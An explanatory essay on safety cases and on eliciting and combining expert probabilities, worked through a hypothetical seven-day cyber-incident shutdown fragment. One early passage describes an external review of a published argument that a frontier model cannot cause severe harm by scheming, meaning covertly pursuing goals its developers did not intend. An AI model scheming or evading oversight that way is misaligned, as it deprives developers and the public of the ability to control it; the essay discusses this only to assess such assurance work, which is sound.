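# Expert probabilities in safety cases and the confidence needed to deploy

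## Safety cases, leaf claims and confidence

A safety case, also called an assurance case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Aerospace, car making, healthcare and high-rise building have since adopted it, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their policies for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), developers did not have to explain how a system's design, checks and tests combine to make it safe until the 1970s, and they began to organise the explanation as a tree of claims resting on evidence only in the 1990s.

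Testing alone can't show that the worst failures are rare enough, because it would take too long. A catastrophic failure in a commercial aircraft has to be rarer than about one in a billion flying hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. The remaining confidence has to come from knowledge of the design, the hazards and the way the engineers worked. Much of that knowledge is judgement, so an expert who knows the system gives a probability for how strongly she believes a claim that no measurement settles.

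The developer writes the safety case and assessors judge it. Bloomfield and Rushby say that assessors review the argument rather than rebuild it. They sometimes commission independent analyses and may write up their own conclusions. An executive or a regulator then decides whether the system is deployed, often with less technical background than the developer or the assessors.

Outside assessors are still rare in frontier AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for third-party auditors with secure access to developers' non-public information. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review done without such access. Six reviewers spent about a day a week for three months on Google DeepMind's published argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers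 did not intend. The reviewers had little contact with the company and could not establish whether the safety case had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was only research.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety-engineering tradition, make the more basic complaint that AI developers start working on safety too late. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and the tests confirm it. In much of the AI literature, they say, the argument that a finished model is safe rests on nobody having found anything wrong with it.

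### The seven-day example

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through a small piece of an AI safety case in enough detail to show what each part does. They started from a template that Goemans and colleagues published in 2024 for an inability argument about cyberattacks, meaning an argument that the model can't carry them out. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, and the template's top claim, its conclusion, is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.

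The top claim rests on two others: that the model would give no real help to attackers who use known methods, and that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Developers can test for the known methods, but they can't test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so the template relies on monitoring after release. Feakins and colleagues object that the template supports the claim about novel attacks with evidence alone and gives no argument connecting the two. Barrett and colleagues supply some of that argument. They argue that when a new type of attack appears, the developer will detect it and take the AI system offline within seven days, and that such an attack will do no more than $1 billion of damage in that time.

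The details are hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues don't offer them as a strong argument. They note that the fragment considers only monetary harm. Its two seven-day periods also start at different points. The seven days for taking the system offline include the time needed to detect the attack, but the historical record behind the $1 billion figure covers the seven days after detection, so it leaves out any damage done before then.

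The seven-day claim rests on three claims below it:

- The detection claim: incident monitoring detects all novel cyberattacks within one day.
- The revision claim: the developer's procedure for revising the safety case produces an updated case within five days of the detection.
- The removal claim: the AI system goes offline within one day of the top claim's becoming false.

These are leaf claims, which sit at the bottom of the tree. Evidence supports them directly, with no further claims in between. Evidence means an observation, measurement or experiment on the system or its surroundings. For the removal claim, the evidence is a successful test of the emergency protocol for taking down a dangerous system.

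One day, five days and one day add up to seven only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. That condition is a side-claim, which is a stated condition that must hold for a step of the argument to be sound. Without it, all three leaf claims could be true while the system is still running on day nine, because the revised case sat over a weekend before anyone acted on it. Each step from evidence to leaf claim also has a side-claim. For the removal claim, it is that the test represented real-world conditions. To accept the fragment, an assessor must therefore believe seven things: three leaf claims on the basis of their evidence, a side-claim for each of them, and the side-claim about delay that joins them.

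Plainly worded claims can still be ambiguous. The one-day period in the removal claim starts when the top claim becomes false. Read literally, that could be when a dangerous attack becomes possible, days before anyone has revised anything. The sum only works if the period starts when the developer finds out. Barrett and colleagues report that they sometimes had trouble working out what the words in the original template meant, and this claim is an example of how that happens.

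A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. The example has two. The first, against the detection claim, is that novel attacks made without any AI have gone unnoticed for many weeks. Barrett and colleagues cite the Stuxnet worm and the Pegasus spyware as attacks that exploited weaknesses undetected for long periods. The second, against the removal claim, is evidence that decision-makers under pressure to keep a system online don't follow the shutdown protocol. The test result may still be accurate, but this evidence undermines the side-claim that the test was representative. An assessor can therefore no longer infer much from a smooth drill about what would happen on a day when shutting down costs the company money.

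Safety engineers classify defeaters by which part of the argument they challenge, because each type needs a different repair. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, and the developer may have to collect better evidence. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound, so more evidence of the same sort does not help.

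If a doubt survives review and the developer proposes to accept it, it becomes a residual doubt, and somebody has to judge that its risk is small enough. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this by supposing that monitoring catches every novel attack but is occasionally a little late. That is a generous assumption, since the one-day limit is half of what the detection claim asserts, and a delay of weeks would make the seven-day claim false. They acknowledge this, and think that the defeater would quite likely stand in practice and that the case would fail if the doubt were large and nobody could reduce it. Even the mild doubt is hard to assess, because an assessor must estimate the harm from an attack whose nature is unknown, the same difficulty that led the template to rely on monitoring.

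### The order of work in Assurance 2.0

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building and judging safety cases, developed by Robin Bloomfield of City, University of London and the safety consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International. Its goal is what they call indefeasible confidence, which means that reviewers have considered every credible doubt thoroughly enough to be sure that no remaining doubt could change the decision. The method is far from universal. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, no more than two of whom named it as a way they gain confidence. Its treatment of probability is unusual because numbers come last and are optional.

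The assessor starts with the logic, checking at each step above the leaves whether the claims below and the side-claim together guarantee the claim above. In the example, the three leaf claims and the side-claim about delay entail the seven-day claim through simple "and" and "if … then" reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby don't accept a step in which the claims only make the conclusion likely. In their view, such a step is either a fallacy or is missing a premise, and the safety flaw may lie in that missing premise.

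Evidence can't meet this standard. Even a well-run drill doesn't entail that executives will remove the system in a real emergency. The assessor therefore weighs the evidence and, if it meets a threshold set in advance, proceeds as if the leaf claim were true. Bloomfield and Rushby advise splitting this into two steps, first from the evidence to a claim about something measured, then from that claim to one about something useful. Here the first claim would be that staff took a system down during a test, and the second is the removal claim. The gap between them is easy to miss when a single box in a diagram covers both. The method doesn't specify the threshold, which Barrett and colleagues presume depends on the system.

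Reviewers then search for defeaters. Once a reviewer attaches a defeater to a claim, that claim and every claim above it count as unsupported until the defeater is resolved. While the hidden attacks and the ignored shutdown protocol remain unanswered, the fragment lends no support to its top claim, however good the rest of it is. A developer can refute a defeater with a counter-argument. If the defeater stands, the developer has to change the system or the argument, or show that the problem is small enough to accept as a residual doubt. For the ignored protocol, Barrett and colleagues suggest having an independent authority oversee the shutdown decision.

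They would have the team check its own argument first, followed by colleagues who did not help write it and then outsiders, with a revision after each round. People who write a safety case generally want it to succeed, but outsiders have no such stake. Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's case, for example, challenged its premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which it followed that a misaligned AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers cited the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which hit 8.5 million Windows machines, and the faulty software that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in August 2012. In both cases, one bad change got through ordinary controls without any stealth.

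In practice, checking the logic and looking for doubts overlap, and Bloomfield and Rushby allow this while a case is under development. But before anyone assigns probabilities, they require that the argument is sound and that the developer has either dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

The logic comes first because probabilities are a poor way to find a gap in an argument. Suppose nobody had written down the side-claim about delay. Experts could be almost certain of all three leaf claims, and a calculation from their answers would give near-certainty for the seven-day claim despite the gap. Once the logic holds, experts can use probabilities to judge how well the evidence supports each leaf claim and how credible each side-claim is. For the removal claim, that means forecasting whether a company's executives would switch off a product that earns money. Barrett and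 colleagues attach illustrative probabilities to the leaf claims and turn to procedures for questioning experts to get real ones.

### Confidence provided and confidence required

Once a case has come through all of this, Bloomfield and Rushby ask "how much confidence does it give us, and how much do we need?" Confidence here is the probability an assessor assigns to a claim being true, and doubt is one minus that probability. The top claim of the cyber case is that deployment does not pose unacceptable risk. The claim specifies neither amount of confidence, so an assessor who only just believes it and one who is highly confident in it could both endorse it.

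Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety claim with confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster says tomorrow will be sunny, and such forecasts of hers have been wrong one time in twenty, then 95% is the confidence to place in the forecast. Even if the forecast were itself a probability, the confidence in it would be a separate number, and the same is true of safety claims. A developer could claim that a system poses no cyber risk, which is hard to believe with much confidence, or that the chance of harm above a stated sum is below a stated percentage, which is easier to believe. High confidence in the weaker claim may be less useful to the decision-maker than moderate confidence in the stronger one, so a confidence figure means little without the exact wording of the claim.

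How much confidence the decision needs depends on the consequences if the claim is false, which the word "unacceptable" doesn't specify. The top claim in Google DeepMind's case was about "severe harm", but the case never defined the term. Its reviewers had to define it themselves, as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The published case also didn't analyse how critical the system was, so the reviewers had no stated requirement to judge its evidence against.

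Barrett and colleagues assume that the required confidence must rise with the harm a failure could cause. The standards ISO 26262, for car electronics, and DO-178C, for aircraft software, specify how much assurance work a given level of risk requires. Frontier AI had no such standard when Barrett and colleagues wrote in 2025, so its developers had to decide for themselves how much was enough.

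## What a probability on a leaf claim means

An expert who puts 0.9 on the removal claim is stating how strongly she believes, given the evidence, that the developer would take the AI system offline within a day. The usual notation is P(C | E), the probability of claim C given evidence E. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) treats it as a subjective probability, a degree of belief that follows the rules of probability. Nobody can put the same company through the same emergency a thousand times and count the shutdowns, so the number isn't a frequency. Two competent assessors can therefore study the same drill and give different numbers without either having miscalculated.

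### Measurements and forecasts

Some leaf claims require almost no judgement. One in the cyber template is that the AI system did not score above a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" baseline on a set of automated tests, and the evidence is the reviewed test result. The claim follows from that result, so Barrett and colleagues say an assessor can set P(C | E) to 1. The removal claim is a forecast about executives, so no record could establish it in this way, and Barrett and colleagues expect probabilities of that kind to be among the harder ones to obtain.

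An expert can easily assign this claim a probability of 1 because it only restates the record. A developer wants to know whether the system would help attackers, and inferring that from the score also takes judgement.

A probability on a leaf claim concerns the gap between a measured claim and a useful one. When Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence in a leaf, they normally give the measured claim a probability of 1, because it should only state what the evidence is. In P(C | E), E is then the measured claim and C is the useful one. In their example, the measured claim is that software tests reached a specified level of coverage (how much of the program they exercised). The useful claim is that the software contains no unreachable code, such as disabled debugging routines that a fault could switch back on.

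They then multiply the assessor's confidence in the claim, assuming the side-claim holds, by her confidence in the side-claim. Suppose an expert is 95% confident in the removal claim provided that the drill represented real conditions, and 80% confident that it did. Her confidence in the removal claim is then 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%. She has to keep the two judgements separate, because if she has already lowered the first figure to allow for drills being unlike emergencies, the multiplication counts the same doubt twice. The product also leaves out the chance that executives would comply even if the drill was unrealistic, so it is a conservative estimate.

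An expert can draw the wrong useful claim from a careful measurement. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) illustrates this with the US Army Air Force's decision about where to add armour to its aircraft during the Second World War. Damaged planes that had returned had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine. These planes had survived heavy damage to the fuselage, while planes with heavy damage to the engine had mostly not returned. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting the armour where there were no holes. An expert who overlooked the missing planes could have given a high probability to the claim that the fuselage needed the armour, even though the count was accurate.

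### Probabilities inside and outside the claim

An assessor might be 95% confident that a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of the occasions that call for it. The one in 1,000 is part of the claim, so Bloomfield and Rushby call it an internal probability, and the argument has to justify it. The 95% is an external probability, the assessor's belief in the claim as a whole. A claim such as "the system is correct" contains no probability, but an assessor can still be 95% confident in it.

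Barrett and colleagues add what they call indirect probability, where a developer shows that it followed a standard linking certain engineering work to a certain failure rate, and infers that the system achieves that rate. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, say that this inference lacks validation and that the standard they examined omits some factors that matter, such as the size of the software. Where a case rests mostly on compliance and expert judgement, they suggest discounting the claim heavily, for example by two of the standard's tenfold bands. A developer whose compliance nominally supports one failure in 10,000 would then claim only one in 100.

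The failure rate inside a claim usually describes uncertainty in the world (aleatoric uncertainty), such as how many sensors will fail during a mission. Confidence in the claim also reflects uncertainty about the world (epistemic uncertainty), such as whether the evidence is conclusive. The distinction looks odd for software, since a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time, and some software experts used to conclude that reliability was meaningless for programs. Bloomfield and colleagues answer that nobody knows beforehand which inputs cause failure or when they will come up in use, and that probability describes this ignorance well enough.

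The distinction matters even when the probability is the same. Suppose Anna thinks that the company would obey its shutdown protocol in nine emergencies out of ten, more or less at random. Ben thinks there is a 90% chance that it would always obey and a 10% chance that it never would. Both put 0.90 on the removal claim. If the company then shuts down a system in a real emergency, Anna stays at 0.90 for the next one, but Ben moves to 1, because his doubt was about what kind of company it is and a single observation settled it. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think that much of the uncertainty in software cases is epistemic, like Ben's, and that expert judgement will therefore remain important in them.

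Assessors often deal with doubt by trading the strength of the claim against confidence in it. In the safety justification for the protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant, doubts about how the software had been developed led to a claim ten times weaker. Bloomfield and colleagues have also seen the reverse. A developer who needs to show a failure probability below one in 1,000, but isn't quite certain of it, builds a strong case for one in 10,000 and then treats the one in 1,000 claim as practically certain.

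They work out how strong that case has to be. Suppose the expert will say only that she has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y. The worst situation compatible with this is that the failure probability is exactly y if she is right and that the system fails every time if she is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy.

For this bound to equal one in 1,000 when y is one in 10,000, x has to be about 0.0009, so the expert needs 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim. At 99%, which most people would call very confident, the bound is about one in 100, ten times worse than the requirement. For a requirement of one in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever claim that much or that anyone would believe them.

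Nearly all the difficulty comes from assuming that a wrong claim means certain failure. If the expert could defend assuming that her figure of one in 10,000 is wrong by at most a factor of 100, the same arithmetic would require only about 91% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues mention this kind of assumption but warn that it is harder to defend.

Even under less extreme assumptions, a small chance of a very bad system raises the average failure probability a lot. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function after a presentation, after receiving further information, and after a group discussion. Three doubted the system so much that they gave it a very high failure rate. The group was about 90% confident that the failure probability was below one in 100, yet its judgements implied an average of one in 100.

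### How much the evidence adds

P(C | E) is what statisticians call a posterior, a probability after taking the evidence into account. The prior, P(C), is the probability before. A high posterior may only mean that the prior was high, and in that case the evidence has done very little. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed confirmation measures to separate the two, and Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several, including these:

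- Keynes (1921): log [P(C | E) / P(C)]
- Eells (1982): P(C | E) − P(C)
- Good, from wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing: log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

Keynes's measure uses the ratio of the posterior to the prior, and Eells's uses the posterior minus the prior. Good's uses the ratio of the probability of the evidence if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule, the evidence multiplies the odds on the claim (the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false) by this ratio.

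Two experts might both finish at 0.95, one having started at 0.90 and the other at 0.30. The evidence raised the first expert's odds from 9 to 19, a factor of about 2, and the second's from 3/7 to 19, a factor of about 44. The table gives all three measures, using logarithms to base 10, and includes two other changes for comparison.

| Change in confidence | Keynes | Eells | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
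| 0.90 to 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 0.30 to 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| 0.90 to 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.04 |
| 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.37 |

By all three measures, going from 0.30 to 0.95 takes much stronger evidence than going from 0.90 to 0.95. In the last two rows, Keynes's and Eells's measures rank the move from 0.30 to 0.50 above the move from 0.90 to 0.99, while Good's ranks them the other way round. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the measures can conflict but expect them to agree when the evidence is strong. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes nine-tenths of the doubt, however, which matters for a critical system, and only Good's measure gives that reduction much weight.

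To use Good's measure, the expert must also consider how often the evidence would appear if the claim were false. For the removal claim, she must ask whether the drill would have gone smoothly at a company whose executives would balk in a real emergency. It probably would, since executives give up nothing in a drill. Suppose the drill succeeds 99% of the time at a company that would comply and 90% of the time at one that wouldn't. A successful drill then multiplies the odds by 1.1, and an expert who started at 0.90 ends just below 0.91. She can honestly report about 91% confidence given the evidence, but almost all of that confidence comes from what she thought of the company before the drill.

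Evidence that looks favourable can even count against a claim. In an example of Good's, a bird-watcher knows that she is in one of two worlds. The first has 100 black ravens and a million other birds. The second has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. She picks a bird at random and it is a black raven. That is about ten times as likely in the second world, so it is evidence against the claim that all ravens are black.

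Once a claim has some evidence, more of the same kind adds little. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second item of evidence, E2, multiplies the claim's probability by P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1), where C is the claim and E1 is the evidence already in hand. This factor is large only if E2 is unlikely given E1 alone but much more likely if the claim is also true. After a long run of passed tests, another pass is already likely, so they recommend seeking a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines the code without running it. Barrett and colleagues apply this to the claim that monitoring detects novel attacks. Monitoring of dark-web chat groups and intelligence shared between company security centres complement each other well only if each detects attacks that the other misses, and an expert has to judge whether they do.

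The most detailed example in the 2025 report has a very high posterior and a rather poor test. The claim is that some software is correct, and the evidence is that it passed its tests. Bloomfield and Rushby model this with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of variables with tables showing how each variable's probability depends on others. They invented the inputs, which they describe as "plucked from the air". They assume that the specification has a 99% probability of being correct, and that a correct specification leads to a correct system 99% of the time and an incorrect one 50% of the time. Engineers also derive the test oracle, which determines whether an output counts as right, from the same specification, so one mistake in the specification can cause errors in both the software and its tests.

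These inputs make the system 98.51% likely to be correct before anyone tests it (0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.50). Passing the test raises this to 99.49%. In the published results, a correct system passes 98.53% of the time and an incorrect one 33.07% of the time. Out of 10,000 such systems, 149 would be incorrect and 49 of those would pass, along with 9,706 of the correct ones. Nearly all the systems that pass are correct because so few were incorrect before the test. A pass only triples the odds that a system is correct, so an assessor who started at 50% would end at about 75%. A failed test doesn't reliably indicate an incorrect system either, since 59.21% of the systems that fail are correct.

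The printed inputs don't quite produce these results. They give an incorrect system a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is bad, which makes the overall false-pass rate about 14%. To get 33.07%, the 30% would have to be about 86%. The conclusion still holds, and the discrepancy supports it, because more than halving the false-pass rate raises the posterior only from 99.49% to about 99.8%.

Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that nobody starts testing until a review has found the specification easy to test against, which makes a good oracle more likely. Incorrect systems now pass 13.33% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by about 7.5. The posterior rises by about a third of a percentage point, to 99.85%. A manager looking only at the posterior might well decide the review wasn't worth the money. Bloomfield and Rushby value this kind of what-if exercise more than the particular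 numbers, and they don't want assessors to apply a confirmation measure as a rigid test.

### Recording ignorance separately

Some researchers think that one probability per claim isn't enough. An expert may say 0.5 because the evidence is evenly balanced or because she has no evidence at all. Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence from the 1960s and 1970s, lets her assign part of her belief to neither true nor false. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, illustrate this with an indicator light. An observer might assign 0.2 to its being on, 0.5 to its being off, and the remaining 0.3 to "on or off, I can't tell". They report that the usual argument for the theory is that ordinary probability doesn't distinguish randomness in the world from a lack of knowledge about it.

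For safety cases, however, Guiochet and colleagues assume that a leaf element can't be false and set disbelief to zero. Confidence and uncertainty then add up to 1, so the expert again supplies only a single number. The assumption also fits the removal claim poorly, since executives might well refuse to shut the system down.

Subjective logic is a related approach that keeps all three quantities. An opinion consists of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1, together with a base rate that serves as the starting probability when there is no evidence. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use it for software that detects traffic cones for a self-driving car. The detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. With r successes, s failures and a constant of 2 that stands for initial ignorance, the calculation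 is:

- belief = r / (r + s + 2) = 0.9558
- disbelief = s / (r + s + 2) = 0.0434
- uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2) = 0.0008

A detector that found 22 cones and missed one would have almost the same success rate, but its uncertainty would be 0.08, about a hundred times as large. Herd and Heinemann then add more uncertainty because they don't know how good the test data are, and they can't work out how much to add from the number of cones.

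The example also confuses two of the probabilities that assessors need to distinguish, the detector's success rate and the assessor's confidence in a claim about its performance. The detector found 95.66% of the test cones. If those cones were a fair sample, an assessor could be almost certain that it finds more than 94% of cones and almost certain that it doesn't find 97%. Belief of 0.9558 in "the model performs well enough" fits neither, because the calculation uses a rate that belongs inside the claim as confidence in the claim.

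Ordinary probability can express ignorance too. Anna and Ben spread their belief differently over the company's possible rates of compliance, and a probability distribution over those rates records the difference. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge this. The subjective-logic opinions they use correspond to a standard family of such distributions, and they defend subjective logic mainly as a convenient way to show uncertainty at each claim and carry it through an argument.

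Bloomfield and Rushby reject both approaches for Assurance 2.0. They argue that such methods are meant to check the logic, weigh the objections and measure the strength of the case all at once, when an assessor should do these separately and in that order. They also see the many competing rules for combining beliefs as a sign that the theory isn't settled. Most of their criticism concerns combining claims higher up the argument. They concede that the methods are plausible for weighing evidence for a single claim, which is what happens at a leaf, though they prefer confirmation measures.

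### What practitioners think of the numbers

Most people who build safety cases for a living don't want probabilities of any kind. Of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively, one viewed them positively, and five had no opinion or gave unclear answers. Only two of the 19 had used such a method on a real system: the supporter and someone whose view was unclear. Of the 13 critics, eleven had heard of the methods but not used them on a real system, and one hadn't heard of them before the interview. The interviewers also recruited from their own professional contacts. The interviews are therefore good evidence that practitioners distrust the numbers, but much weaker evidence about how well the numbers work.

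Several of them didn't trust the methods' results, and the interviewers report the view that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people outside the field may trust it. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, supports this worry. Beforehand, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers were worried about how the seals would behave in the cold. But a developer who leaves out the numbers still has to use words, which can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, whose planners read the words "fair chance" in different ways, and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure.

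One participant asked whom to trust if two assessors give totally different numbers. Nine of the 19 participants named subjectivity as a barrier, but they meant qualitative assessment as well, and all of them relied on some form of review by others. Such disagreement seems more like a reason to ask for numbers than a reason to avoid them. Two reviewers who both write "adequately supported" may be as far apart as 0.70 and 0.99, and neither will find out unless somebody asks for a figure.

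Another participant didn't want to have to defend to a regulator 86% confidence that a system wouldn't hurt anyone. But if the assessors have 14% doubt about that claim, they have it whether or not anyone writes it down, and the regulator would presumably want to know about it.

Ten participants said they wouldn't know how to interpret a result. Without a threshold, nobody can tell whether 0.82 is high or whether 0.87 would be enough.

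The objection about effort is stronger. Thirteen participants named extra work as a barrier to assessing confidence, and some quantitative methods require several numbers for each element of an argument, which may have 500 elements. Developers could reduce the work by asking experts only about the leaf claims that need judgement, since a claim that restates a test record gets a probability of 1.

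The remaining doubt bears most directly on leaf claims. One participant thought that people may understand their own processes very well and still be unable to express that understanding as a number. The only supporter had found that experts could do this, and did it more easily when someone gave them a starting figure, even an arbitrary one, and asked them to adjust it in light of the evidence.

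## Asking experts for probabilities and combining their answers

Elicitation is a planned procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts. Part of its purpose is to record what the experts thought the question meant and which evidence they had in mind, so that others can check later. An assessor who just phoned someone who knows the company, asked how likely the removal claim is to be true, and wrote down the answer would have no such record. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, was written for conservation biologists, who often have to decide before the data exist. It recommends treating expert judgements as carefully as experimental data, and allows two weeks to four months for preparation and two to six weeks for questioning one group.

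### From the question to the recorded answer

The first step is to write a question whose answer someone could check. For the removal claim, the question must specify when the one-day period starts: "Suppose the developer's safety team confirms in writing that a new type of attack has made the system's risk unacceptable. How likely is it that no customer can use the system 24 hours later?" Hemming and colleagues want at least two specialists, preferably from outside the panel, to review the draft. They also prefer to ask about frequencies where possible, because people misread those questions less. The removal question would then ask in how many of 100 such emergencies, at companies like this one, the system would be offline within 24 hours.

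Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and reputation are poor guides to which experts will judge well. They recommend 10 to 20 people with varied backgrounds, although groups gain little accuracy beyond 6 to 12 members. A panel on the removal claim needs engineers who know how the shutdown works and people who have watched executives decide whether to withdraw a product. It shouldn't include anyone whose bonus depends on the launch.

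All the experts should get the same evidence. Otherwise, two answers may differ only because one expert had read the drill report and the other hadn't. Hemming and colleagues recommend withholding background data until after the first estimates, because experts tend to stick too closely to any figure they see. An assessor of a safety case can't fully follow this advice. She wants P(C | E), so the experts have to see E from the start, but she can still withhold other people's estimates.

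The experts then train, usually on practice questions whose answers will soon be known, such as questions about the weather or stock prices. Hemming and colleagues advise against asking more than 15 to 20 questions in one day of face-to-face elicitation, so the seven judgements in the seven-day example would fit easily into one day.

Each expert then answers alone. An analyst charts the answers under codenames and sends them back with everyone's reasons. A facilitator leads a discussion, asking, for instance, what could make the true answer much higher or lower. After the discussion, the experts answer again in private, and the analyst combines these second answers.

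Hemming and colleagues give an example in which the discussion helped. A panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one of the experts gave 0.50 or less, but the remaining expert's figure was so high that the average was 10.16. Only three experts changed their answers after the discussion, and the average fell to 0.32, much closer to the true value of 0.14. This is a single example chosen by advocates of the method, but it shows how one extreme answer can distort an average and why it helps to ask for the reasons behind it.

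The outlier may be right, so Hemming and colleagues publish each expert's second answer next to the combined one. Dissent matters even more in a safety case, because a dissenter's reason can be a defeater. If one expert gives the removal claim 0.60 because the shutdown order needs a signature from the head of sales, the assessor should send the argument back to the reviewers instead of averaging the 0.60 with the other answers. She should ask for probabilities again once someone has dealt with the signature requirement.

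### Delphi, SHELF and IDEA

The main protocols differ in how much the experts talk to each other and in who produces the final answer. In a Delphi study, the experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again until they agree closely enough. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, found that studies estimating single values have required anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version needs no such threshold because it fixes the number of rounds and then averages the experts' answers.

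In the Sheffield elicitation framework (SHELF), a facilitator takes each expert's judgement separately, then brings the group together to discuss them and settle on one probability distribution. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them all.

Hemming and colleagues describe the IDEA procedure ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). As in SHELF, the experts hold a discussion, but they answer privately before and after it and don't have to agree. The discussion lets them share evidence and find out whether they have read the question the same way. The analyst then combines their answers.

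Soares and colleagues, writing for a health-economics society, think SHELF may suit subjects about which very little is known, since the experts can draw on each other's knowledge. But SHELF needs an experienced facilitator, and consensus can make the group look more certain than its members are. That is a serious drawback in a safety case, where disagreement among competent people is a reason for doubt. Delphi preserves disagreement if the analyst doesn't insist on consensus, but two experts may never find out that they understood the question differently. IDEA looks like the better compromise for most leaf claims.

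IDEA is also known for its four-part question, which Hemming and colleagues use mostly for quantities. For the number of hours needed to take the system offline, the facilitator would ask:

1. What is the lowest plausible number of hours?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the extremes first makes experts think about unusual cases before they settle on a favourite number. Because they choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale the ranges before comparing them. If L, U and B are the lowest, highest and best estimates, C is the expert's stated confidence and S is the common level, the rescaled range runs

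from B − (B − L) × S/C to B + (U − B) × S/C.

Suppose an expert gives a lower limit of 6 hours, an upper limit of 22 hours, a best estimate of 12 hours, and 60% confidence in the range. Rescaling to a common confidence level of 80% widens her range to between 4 and about 25 hours, which moves her upper limit past the one-day deadline. She sees the new range before the second round and can change her answer if it isn't what she meant.

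For a single event, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth part and ask only for the lowest, highest and best probability. Otherwise the expert would have to say how probable it is that her probability is right, which most people find baffling. For the removal claim, experts could be asked either for the probability that the company meets the deadline or for the number of hours removal will take. Asking about hours also shows whether an expert expects the company to beat the deadline easily or only just, but somebody must then convert the answers into a probability. The basic IDEA protocol doesn't include a tested way of doing that.

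### Combining five answers

Suppose five experts, after discussion, assign the removal claim probabilities of 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The analyst could combine them by taking the mean, the median or the average of the log-odds. For the log-odds average, she converts each probability to odds (1.5, 4, 9, 19 and 99), averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability.

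| Rule | Confidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.848 | 0.152 |
| Median | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Log-odds average | 0.909 | 0.091 |

The mean leaves about two-thirds more doubt than the log-odds average, although the confidence figures look close together. If the developer had set 0.90 as the threshold for accepting the claim, the claim would fail on the mean, just pass on the median and pass on the log-odds average. Someone who saw the experts' answers first could choose whichever rule gave the result they wanted, so the team should choose the rule before asking the experts.

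The rules also differ in how much one expert can change the result. If the most confident expert moves from 0.99 to 0.999, the doubt in the log-odds average falls from 0.091 to 0.059, while the mean barely changes and the median doesn't change at all. An expert who says 1 makes the log-odds average 1, whatever the others think. If the most doubtful expert drops from 0.60 to 0.10, the mean falls to 0.748 and the log-odds average to 0.856. The median stays at 0.90, even though one expert is now convinced that the company won't shut the system down.

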